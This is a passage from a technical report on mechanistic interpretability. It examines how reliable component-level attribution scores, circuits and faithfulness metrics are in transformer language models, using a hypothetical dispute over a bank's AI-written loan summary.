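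A scoring method could also do well on artificial test models and still fail on a real one. Tracr compiles a written program into a transformer, so researchers know the model's correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs from a benchmark, and in 99 of them every interaction was effectively zero. Tracr keeps each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so the effects mostly add.

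### The indirect object circuit

The indirect object circuit is a good place to study interactions because Wang and colleagues worked out what its heads do before anyone measured the interaction term. Given the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit's 26 heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the other.

| Class of head | Number | Role |
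|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", find that word and pass on the first "John"'s position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
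| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to a name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly copy names when the name movers are missing |

The "S" in "S-inhibition heads" stands for the subject, "John". The heads mainly pass each other information about position. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal from the induction and duplicate token heads, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Substituting outputs from a sentence with a different repeated name at the same positions had less than 8% of that effect.

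Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model rules out names that appear twice, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the sentence, and the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the longer prompt did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

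Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly. They removed all three name movers to check whether they had missed any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads whose direct effect had grown and selected the eight strongest. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names, and two favour the subject.

These heads show why a circuit can reproduce a behaviour and still be incomplete. The full circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference, and a simpler version without backup or negative heads comes about as close. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the whole model and comparing how well each still did the task. If a model has two parallel routes to an answer and the circuit includes only one, removing that route disables the circuit but not the model.

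The full circuit passed this test when random sets or whole classes of heads were removed. But a search for the most damaging sets, adding one head at a time, found a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even this well-studied circuit therefore omits something the model can use.

### Interactions between the heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction term for each head on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in the corrupted version. "L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

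| Head | Class | PIE (restoration) | INT | NIE (removal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the highest restoration score of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by removal. L9H6 ranks second by restoration but 142nd by removal, and removing it improves the model's performance on average. An investigator using only removal scores could easily conclude that L9H6 works against the right answer, even though the head's own output strongly supports that answer.

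Restoration has the opposite problem with L5H5. This head ranks second by removal because later heads need the position signal, but restoring it alone has almost no effect. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name and presumably contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for the name movers to copy, so steering the name movers barely changes the difference between those two names. All nine induction, duplicate token and previous token heads rank in the top 26 by removal, but only L5H5 does by restoration, at rank 19.

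These scores are averages, and the restoration scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the average is weak evidence of what caused a single disputed output.

When an investigator removes several components, their interactions with one another also matter. For two components,

$$\text{loss}(A,B)=\text{loss}(A)+\text{loss}(B)+\text{xINT}(A,B)$$

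where xINT is their cross-interaction. It is positive if either component matters more once the other has gone, and negative if it matters less. The redundant heads have a cross-interaction of +1 and the jointly necessary heads one of −1, so its sign is the reverse of the sign of INT in those two cases. A larger set has a term for every pair, every group of three and so on. For 26 heads, that makes about 67 million terms.

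FFN layers also interact. In the later-year task, removing FFN layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 0.374, and removing layer 2 lowers it by 0.517. Removing both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues infer that the two layers are partly redundant. FFN layer 0 has a negative cross-interaction with each of the next three layers, as one would expect if those layers depend on its output.

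The largest such effect they report involves all 144 of the model's attention heads. Removing the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. Removing all the heads did less damage than removing the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, and removing them then lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name and removing them raises the logit difference by 1.08, so no single fixed score for these heads would be right in both situations.

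The measurements also complicate the account of backup heads. If the backups take over from the name movers, removing a backup should hurt performance more once the name movers have been removed. This is true of L10H2, whose removal effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. L11H2 changes from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four heads that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Wang and colleagues selected heads by direct effect and replaced outputs with averages, so the difference in method may explain part of the disagreement.

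When the name movers are removed, the negative head L10H7 changes more than any of the backup heads. Its effect on the logit difference goes from about −1.25 to +0.27, a change of about 1.5. Much of what looks like backup therefore comes from a negative head no longer lowering the logit difference.

### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against removing the interaction term to report a purer score. Ranking heads by PIE leaves out those that act through other heads, such as L5H5. Choosing more similar prompts shrinks the term, but it can also hide part of the circuit. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, both versions contain a repeated name, and all four induction heads drop out of the top 26.

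They recommend reporting the interaction as its own finding. In the indirect object circuit, a large PIE with a negative INT usually marks a name mover or similar head whose effect the rest of the model can partly replace. A PIE near zero with a positive INT marks a head that has an effect only in combination with others. A negative PIE with a positive INT marks a head that works against the answer while other heads limit its effect.

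Measuring both removal and restoration scores takes little compute, because it needs only two patched runs per component instead of one. Covering all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take 2,048 patched runs per prompt pair. A supplier who reported only removal scores for the loan summary would therefore have little excuse for leaving out the restoration scores. If the two scores for a head differed greatly, an examiner would know not to read either as the head's fixed share of the output.

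The diagnosis is less certain for an unmapped circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could match the signs to roles because Wang and colleagues had already established the roles, and because GPT-2 small divides this task among fairly distinct groups of heads. Where many components share the work, each interaction term may mix several relationships. Even in the GPT-2 small circuit, induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. The term can show that a single score is unreliable, but finding out why still requires experiments on groups of components.

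### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage self-repair, but it isn't necessary for it.

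Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct contribution to the most likely token's logit, and then how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. If the damage only spread through the model, the logit should fall by at least the direct contribution. For most prompts and layers it fell by less, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

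To find out why, they compared every later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, and the FFN layers that normally lowered the top token's logit lowered it less. As a hypothetical case, if a layer contributes 2.0 directly, and removing it makes a later attention layer contribute 0.8 more and an FFN layer subtract 0.7 less, the logit falls by only 0.5.

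McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. It is usually only partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, 2024) added evidence of it in attention layers.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that layers also counteract one another in intact models. The study compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If the two vectors are equally long, this means that the second layer cancels about a fifth of what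 the first one added.

Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Removing a layer would then also remove some of the correction that counteracts it, so the loss would be smaller than the layer's direct contribution suggests.

The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model in which the indirect object circuit was found, so that circuit may understate how much components interact in newer models. The pattern was strongest on numbers, dates and punctuation, which make up much of a loan file. However, Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers and the direction of their vectors, and one layer can cancel part of another's vector without changing the logit in dispute.

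### Shapley values by sampling

Because single scores can miss interactions, some methods score components by their effects in many different combinations. The Shapley value is the best known. For component $i$ among $n$ components,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[V(S_i(R)\cup\{i\})-V(S_i(R))\big]$$

where $R$ runs over all the orders in which someone could switch the components on, $S_i(R)$ is the set already on before $i$, and $V$ is the model's performance with only that set active.

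The Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties, as Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*. The scores add up to the total. Components with identical effects in every combination get equal scores. A component that never changes anything gets zero. If the investigator adds two performance measures together, each component's score on the combined measure is the sum of its scores on the two.

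The full calculation is impossible for a large model, since just 20 components can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts in Mixtral 8x7B, which, like DeepSeek-V3, splits its FFN layers into experts. Each order gives 256 combinations to test, or up to 256,000 in all. The analysis covered arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities, and took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take about a million runs per prompt, compared with 1,024 for ordinary patching.

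Dixit and colleagues found that the resulting ranking predicted the effect of removing experts together. They ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then tested the model on a separate set of school mathematics problems, on which it normally scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%. Removing just one of the highest-ranked experts reduced it by about as much, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. Removing the single lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy. These results support the ranking as a guide to which experts the model can do without, but the study did not compare it with a ranking based on removing each expert separately, which takes less compute.

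The average also hides interactions between components. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual contributions cannot show whether two units duplicate or depend on each other, and that pairs need their own analysis. On average, half of the other components are still off when a component is added, so most of the combinations behind its score are heavily damaged versions of the model that no user will run. A high Shapley value means that the component matters across those versions, but a dispute about a loan summary concerns the intact model.

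### Regression on random ablations

Shah and colleagues take a different approach in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They switch off random sets of components many times, record the output each time, and fit the equation

$$\text{predicted output}=w_0+\sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if component $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the component's score. Each random set costs one run. An ordinary least-squares fit for 1,024 heads and 32 FFN layers has 1,057 unknown numbers, so it needs at least that many runs for a single output, and usually far more to keep the noise down. Shah and colleagues report that such scores predict the effects of new ablations in both image and language models.

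The two heads at the start of this section show how the scores depend on the number of components switched off. Suppose the investigator switches each head off independently with the same probability. With enough runs, the fitted weights are:

| Chance of switching each head off | Redundant heads | Jointly necessary heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

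The regression behaves like removal when few components are ablated, because the other head is usually on, and like restoration when many are. When half are ablated, it gives the same result as the Shapley value. A report of regression scores therefore has to include the fraction of components ablated.

Regression lets the investigator check predictions on new random sets, but a good overall fit can hide an interaction. At 50%, the equation for redundant heads predicts outputs of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, when the actual outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The correlation is 0.82, yet every prediction is off by 0.25, and the equation wrongly implies that switching off one head will halve the effect.

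In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of components add up in GPT-2 small. They intervened on two components at once and subtracted the components' separate effects from the joint effect. For many pairs of attention heads, and of FFN layers, the joint effect was clearly above or below the sum of the separate effects. They take this as evidence that the linear approximation, which Shah and colleagues and others had found useful, does not hold in general.

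### Searching for a set of components

Yan and colleagues look for the set of at most $S$ components with the largest joint effect, instead of scoring each component individually. Trying every set is infeasible because GPT-2 small has about $10^{19}$ different sets of 14 heads. One shortcut is to take the heads with the highest individual scores. Another is a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect of those already chosen. To select 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, the greedy search needs about 47,000 intervention runs, each over the whole dataset, while individual scoring needs 384.

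The method learns a mask over the components, with an added penalty that pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1, and stops when the set of selected components is small enough. The number of runs does not grow directly with the number of components, although each run takes longer in a larger model.

They tested it on gender bias, with the same pronoun swap as Vig and colleagues and a similar measure, the proportional change in the ratio of two continuations' probabilities. These are the results for GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, a set of 44 sentences:

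| Method | Effect, 10% of heads | Effect, 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Highest individual scores | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy search | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Multi-component tracing | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

The new method came close to the greedy search in a tiny fraction of the time. Choosing heads by their individual scores did somewhat worse, reaching about 86% of the greedy result at 40% of heads. Individual scores were less dependable on Llama-3.2-1B, where the joint effect of the top-ranked heads fell from 0.450 to 0.366 as their share rose from 10% to 40% of heads. The new method did worse than individual scores at 10%, with a joint effect of 0.366, but reached 2.449 at 40%.

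The gap looks much bigger for FFN neurons. With up to 10% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, individual scores give an effect of 127 on a set of sentences about professions, and the new method gives 1,320. But the measure exaggerates joint effects. Two changes that each triple the ratio have an effect of 2 each, which sums to 4. If their effects on the logits add, the two changes together multiply the ratio by 9, which is an effect of 8. Some of the apparent cooperation between neurons may therefore come from measuring a ratio instead of a logit difference. The same objection applies to the neuron experiments by Vig and colleagues, where the joint effect was also far larger than the sum of the separate ones.

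The method can also combine heads and FFN layers if each FFN layer counts as one unit. When Yan and colleagues pooled individual neurons with heads, it chose almost only neurons. With whole FFN layers, it selected eight heads and two FFN layers as the best set of ten for simple arithmetic with variables in LLaMA-13B. They caution that the training needs tuning and may not find the best possible set. They also have to specify one target measure in advance, and most of the models they used had fewer than two billion parameters.

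For the loan summary, an investigator could use such a search to find, say, five heads whose joint removal eliminates the word "irregular". This result would allow a claim about responsibility, although it would not assign each head a share. Suppose the word remains when the investigator removes only four of the heads and disappears when they also remove the fifth. By Chockler and Halpern's definition, the fifth head then has a responsibility of at least 1/5. Checking all five heads this way takes five more runs. The true figure could be higher if a smaller set would also work, and proving that none exists would require the exhaustive search that the method is meant to avoid.

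## How repeatable the scores are and what they leave unexplained

Two investigators who score the same model on the same task would often report substantially different components, because small differences in prompts and method can change the result. An examiner would expect closer agreement. Even if the scores were perfectly repeatable, they would address a narrower question than most disputes involve.

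### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect object circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the circuit in several other ways. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but had tested it by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they replaced components at every token position. It also fell when they took the replacements from a single other prompt instead of an average, though for connections this difference was not statistically significant.

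A circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit alone has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by taking the percentages first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit that matches the model on average can fail to match it on many single prompts.

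Miller and colleagues argue that part of the disagreement has no correct resolution. They examined a tiny compiled transformer that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same in every prompt. Swapping in the connection's value from another prompt changes nothing, so the connection is outside the circuit by that test, but it counts as inside if the test is to set its value to zero, because that destroys the position information. The right circuit depends on whether the task includes working out positions. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same set of choices. The MIB benchmark has since fixed these choices for all entrants, which makes methods comparable but does not settle which task an investigator ought to test.

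### New samples of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it would vary if someone repeated the study. They first scored every connection in GPT-2 small by exact patching. The standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically about half its average. When they estimated the scores with a fast gradient method, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

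An average can be precise even when individual scores vary this much. If a score has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.05. But circuit discovery then applies a cut-off, and a slightly different sample of prompts can move connections near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from each original, picking prompts at random with repeats allowed, and ran a gradient-based search for circuits on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

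| How the prompts varied | Average Jaccard index | Share of outputs where the circuit disagreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their connections. Resampling reduced repeatability more than new prompts did, but a resampled dataset also holds less information, since it repeats some prompts and omits over a third of the originals. The last row also leaves out subject–verb agreement, because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Circuits for that task gave a different output from one of the Llama models about three-quarters of the time, so some of the improvement in the last column probably comes from dropping the task.

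Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the prompts. On the later-year task, two settings of the same gradient method produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only three. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so this measure gave no reason to prefer either. On the indirect object task, two methods found circuits with six and nine connections that shared only one. But both of these circuits matched the model poorly, disagreeing with it on 69% of prompts, so their differences are hardly surprising.

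Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The average in their own resampling test was well below that. A supplier could report this average without disclosing anything about the model's weights, since it is a single number.

### Different circuits with the same function

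In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that low overlap can make the problem look worse than it is. In their copying task, the prompt contains a sequence such as "A B C D", then other words, then "A B C", and the model should produce "D". Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, from rare to common, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that can be replaced with little change to the output.

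The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but circuits from one frequency band also worked on the others. The different connections are therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare words differently. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a single band also produced different circuits that did the same job. Makou and colleagues conclude that each run of ACDC finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

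A finding of no difference could also come from a test that never detects one, so the researchers checked the test on small transformers trained on a task with two rules. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six, the test correctly found different circuits with different functions.

They could see the interchangeability only by testing the exact connections ACDC had chosen. A more common and more lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, which inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Their results also suggest that Méloux and colleagues' low overlaps are partly due to the search method. In Pythia models above 160 million parameters, gradient-based circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

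If a supplier's circuit for "irregular" leaves out a head, that is weak evidence that the head had no part in producing the word, since another run of the search might have included it. Components that appear in most runs are safer to report.

### Random networks and random heads

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that attribution, probing and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. It compares these results to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses at the time found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper recommends testing each interpretability finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

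Ranking components can make noise look meaningful, because some component always ranks first. If the scores of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were pure noise, the highest would usually be more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. That head might look important on a chart, and a researcher could probably think of a role for it.

An untrained network is an awkward control for a circuit because it cannot do the task and so has no behaviour to explain. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls inside a trained model. One copies the same heads' activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The paper attributes the effect to the circuit only if the original patch to the circuit's heads outperforms both controls. Such controls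 can show that the chosen heads are special on a task, but not that the researcher's description of what they do is correct.

### The same heads under a different instruction

A score can also change because the model is doing a different task with the same text. In October 2026, Mohapatra and Bassett tested this on five open models from four families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*). Each prompt stated whether each of three one-way links was present: A to B, B to C, and A to C. They paired the same facts with two instructions, one asking whether both steps of the path from A through B to C were present and the other asking about the direct link from A to C.

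In each model, the researchers chose three heads and one later point in the residual stream. They measured a head's influence by pushing its output slightly in a fixed direction and recording the response at a later site. In the smallest model, changing the instruction more than doubled the first head's influence on the third, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and moved its influence on the second from −0.0145 to almost zero.

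They also measured importance, the drop in the correct answer's lead under mean ablation. The pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance in the four models they compared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the late point in the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance pattern, so the heads could alter it only slightly. When they compared the three heads alone, importance changed more than influence in two of the four models.

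A second experiment is more convincing. Mohapatra and Bassett asked Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B about fact 1, then edited an early internal vector to make each model behave as if the question were about fact 2. They also tested the reverse edit. Across both directions, each model switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed. Random edits changed none of the 1,024 answers tested.

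The same heads now responded to a different fact. Fact 2's share of the response rose by 97.1 percentage points for one head in Gemma and by 91.8 for the corresponding head in Qwen. Yet restoring either head's original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer. A head can therefore change its role almost completely but have little effect on the answer by itself, as one would expect if many components switch together.

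Finally, they tried to predict how a later head would respond to a change in an earlier one. For each prompt, they fitted one linear map to the model's original state and another to its edited state. Using the map for the matching state instead of the average of the two maps reduced squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. They fitted the maps on the same prompts they used for prediction, so it is unclear whether the maps would work on new prompts.

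This is why the bank in the loan example should be careful about reusing scores. A head's score on "summarize this file" may not apply to "list the risks in this file", even for the same applicant and model.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

More prompts and better estimates would remove some of this variation, but not non-identifiability, where two incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. The invented network below has two inputs, A and B, and four hidden units. It should output 1 when exactly one input is on. Its output is 1 if the total in the last column is above 0.5.

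| A | B | Unit 1: A without B | Unit 2: B without A | Unit 3: A + B | Unit 4: both | Units 1 + 2 | Unit 3 − 2 × unit 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 perfectly reproduce the network's correct answers without the others, and so do units 3 and 4. A researcher who found the first circuit could report that the network detects when only one input is on, while a researcher who found the second could report that it counts the inputs that are on and cancels the result when both are. Even the second circuit can be read in more than one way, because unit 3 could represent "how many inputs are on" or "at least one is on".

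Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such cases in a trained network small enough to check every circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the same function as the example. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy and, on average, about 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare neurons.

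The toy results don't settle how many explanations a language model would allow, because a language model has far more parts than these networks but must also do far more with them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Makou and colleagues' circuits are evidence that the problem persists in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, though in a milder form, because the circuits used different connections for apparently the same computation.

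An engineer who wants to predict or control the output can use any explanation that works. But a supplier who tells an examiner that the model wrote "irregular" *because* of a particular route needs to rule out the other routes, which a good faithfulness score cannot do.

### The impossibility theorem

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a related limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that score input features and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

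The theorem also assumes that the possible models include sufficiently complicated functions. Under these assumptions, any score can occur with any behaviour of the model near the feature's current value. In the worst case, a person who sees only the score can therefore do no better than guess whether raising the feature slightly would raise or lower the output.

Two hypothetical models each have one input, income, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first model's output equals income. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 when income is 0.5, then falls to 1 when income is 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the current value, so any complete method gives income a score of 1 in both models. But a small rise in income from its current value increases the first output and decreases the second.

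As stated, the theorem does not cover heads and FFN layers, but a component's score has a similar gap. If replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 2.0, the effect of making half that change to the output is still unknown.

Arora and colleagues reasonably argue that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka Attribution, because the method trains directly on the task. Its scores don't have to be complete or linear, and they are trained to predict what happens when components are actually replaced. But falling outside the theorem's assumptions does not guarantee that the method works. The training supports claims about the prompts, replacements and circuit sizes it used, and the theorem is still a sensible warning against inferring other behaviour from a score.

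*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate features fail even on very simple functions when the features are correlated, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. It therefore trains networks to learn the groups as part of making the prediction. This helps someone building a new model but doesn't explain one already in use.

The theorem only limits conclusions drawn from the scores alone. An investigator with access to the model can take the simpler approach of changing the feature or the component and running the model again.

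### Where, how, why and whether it was justified

Even if all these problems were solved and every investigator agreed that one head carried the salary gap to the word "irregular", the score would show only where in the model the computation happened, which is one of several questions the applicant's complaint raises.

Explaining how this happened requires knowing what the head read, what it wrote and how later components used it. Wang and colleagues needed path patching, attention patterns and copying tests to explain this for a task involving two names in a sentence. Attribution to training data addresses the separate question of why training produced a head that treats this gap as irregularity.

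An examiner needs facts from outside the network to judge whether the output was justified, and has to decide whether "irregular income" is a fair description of parental leave. The head could have the same score if the applicant had really lost three jobs. A model can reach a false statement through the mechanism it normally uses for true ones, and an examiner couldn't tell the two apart from the score.

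### Matching a claim to its evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) sets out what evidence each kind of claim needs. It uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose lower rungs, observation and intervention, match the split between correlational and causal scores. An intervention shows an average effect under the conditions tested. The top rung is for counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one without further assumptions.

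Their example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the evidence supports "refusal is decodable here", but not "this layer computes refusal". If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal on the tested prompts, but it may not be *the* refusal mechanism or work against new kinds of attack. The same standard, applied to the loan summary, would look like this:

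| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The payment gap is readable from this layer | A probe that predicts the gap on new files |
| This head makes "irregular" more likely in summaries of this kind | Patching over a stated set of files, with the replacement described |
| Without this head, this summary would not have said "irregular" | Patching on this file, with a statement of what stayed fixed |
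| This head is the cause of the word | The test above, and tests that rule out other sufficient routes |
| The model handles all parental leave this way | Repeated tests on other applicants, wordings and instructions |

An investigator who has the weights and the exact prompt can test the claim in the third row directly by rerunning the summary with the head's output replaced, but the result depends on the replacement used.

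Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often the wording implied stronger evidence than the method could provide. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, often because they used verbs such as "encodes" or said "the circuit" instead of "a circuit". The figure depends on how strictly one reads those verbs, and Joshi and colleagues take it as a sign of unsettled vocabulary, not of unreliable findings. An examiner from outside the field would be more likely than a specialist to read the claims the stronger way.

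### Heads and layers as units

Anyone using these scores also assumes that a head or an FFN layer is a sensible thing to score. Mohapatra and Bassett's heads followed different facts depending on the task, so it would be wrong to call one "the head that reads fact 1". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that heads and neurons often don't match any meaningful function. They also doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and think the best division depends on whether someone wants to control the network's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Biologists likewise study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one of these as the real level.

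Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to learn the parts instead of taking them from the architecture. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and trains them so that only a few matter for any given input. Switching off the others in any combination, including combinations chosen to do as much damage as possible, must not change the output much. If removing subcomponents A and B together is harmless but removing either alone is not, both count as important, although a test that only removed them together would miss both.

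Some of the resulting subcomponents in attention layers span several heads, which suggests that a head can be too small a unit as well as too large. Braun and colleagues used the subcomponents to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Their model has only four layers and 67 million parameters, about half the parameter count of GPT-2 small, so it is too early to know whether the method would work on a model a bank might use.

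Heads and layers have one advantage over learned parts for accountability, because the architecture fixes them and two examiners with the same weights will identify the same ones. Learned parts depend on training settings, so an examiner would have to check how the model was divided as well as the scores.

### From one token to a long answer

The evidence comes mostly from single tokens in small open models. Méloux and colleagues had enough computing power to calculate exact scores for every connection only in GPT-2 small. Makou and colleagues' extraction took about 736 hours of GPU time for models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Mohapatra and Bassett used larger models, but instructed them to reply with a single letter and no explanation, and turned off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model writes out reasoning before answering. A current frontier system may write thousands of tokens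 of reasoning, use other software and then produce several pages.

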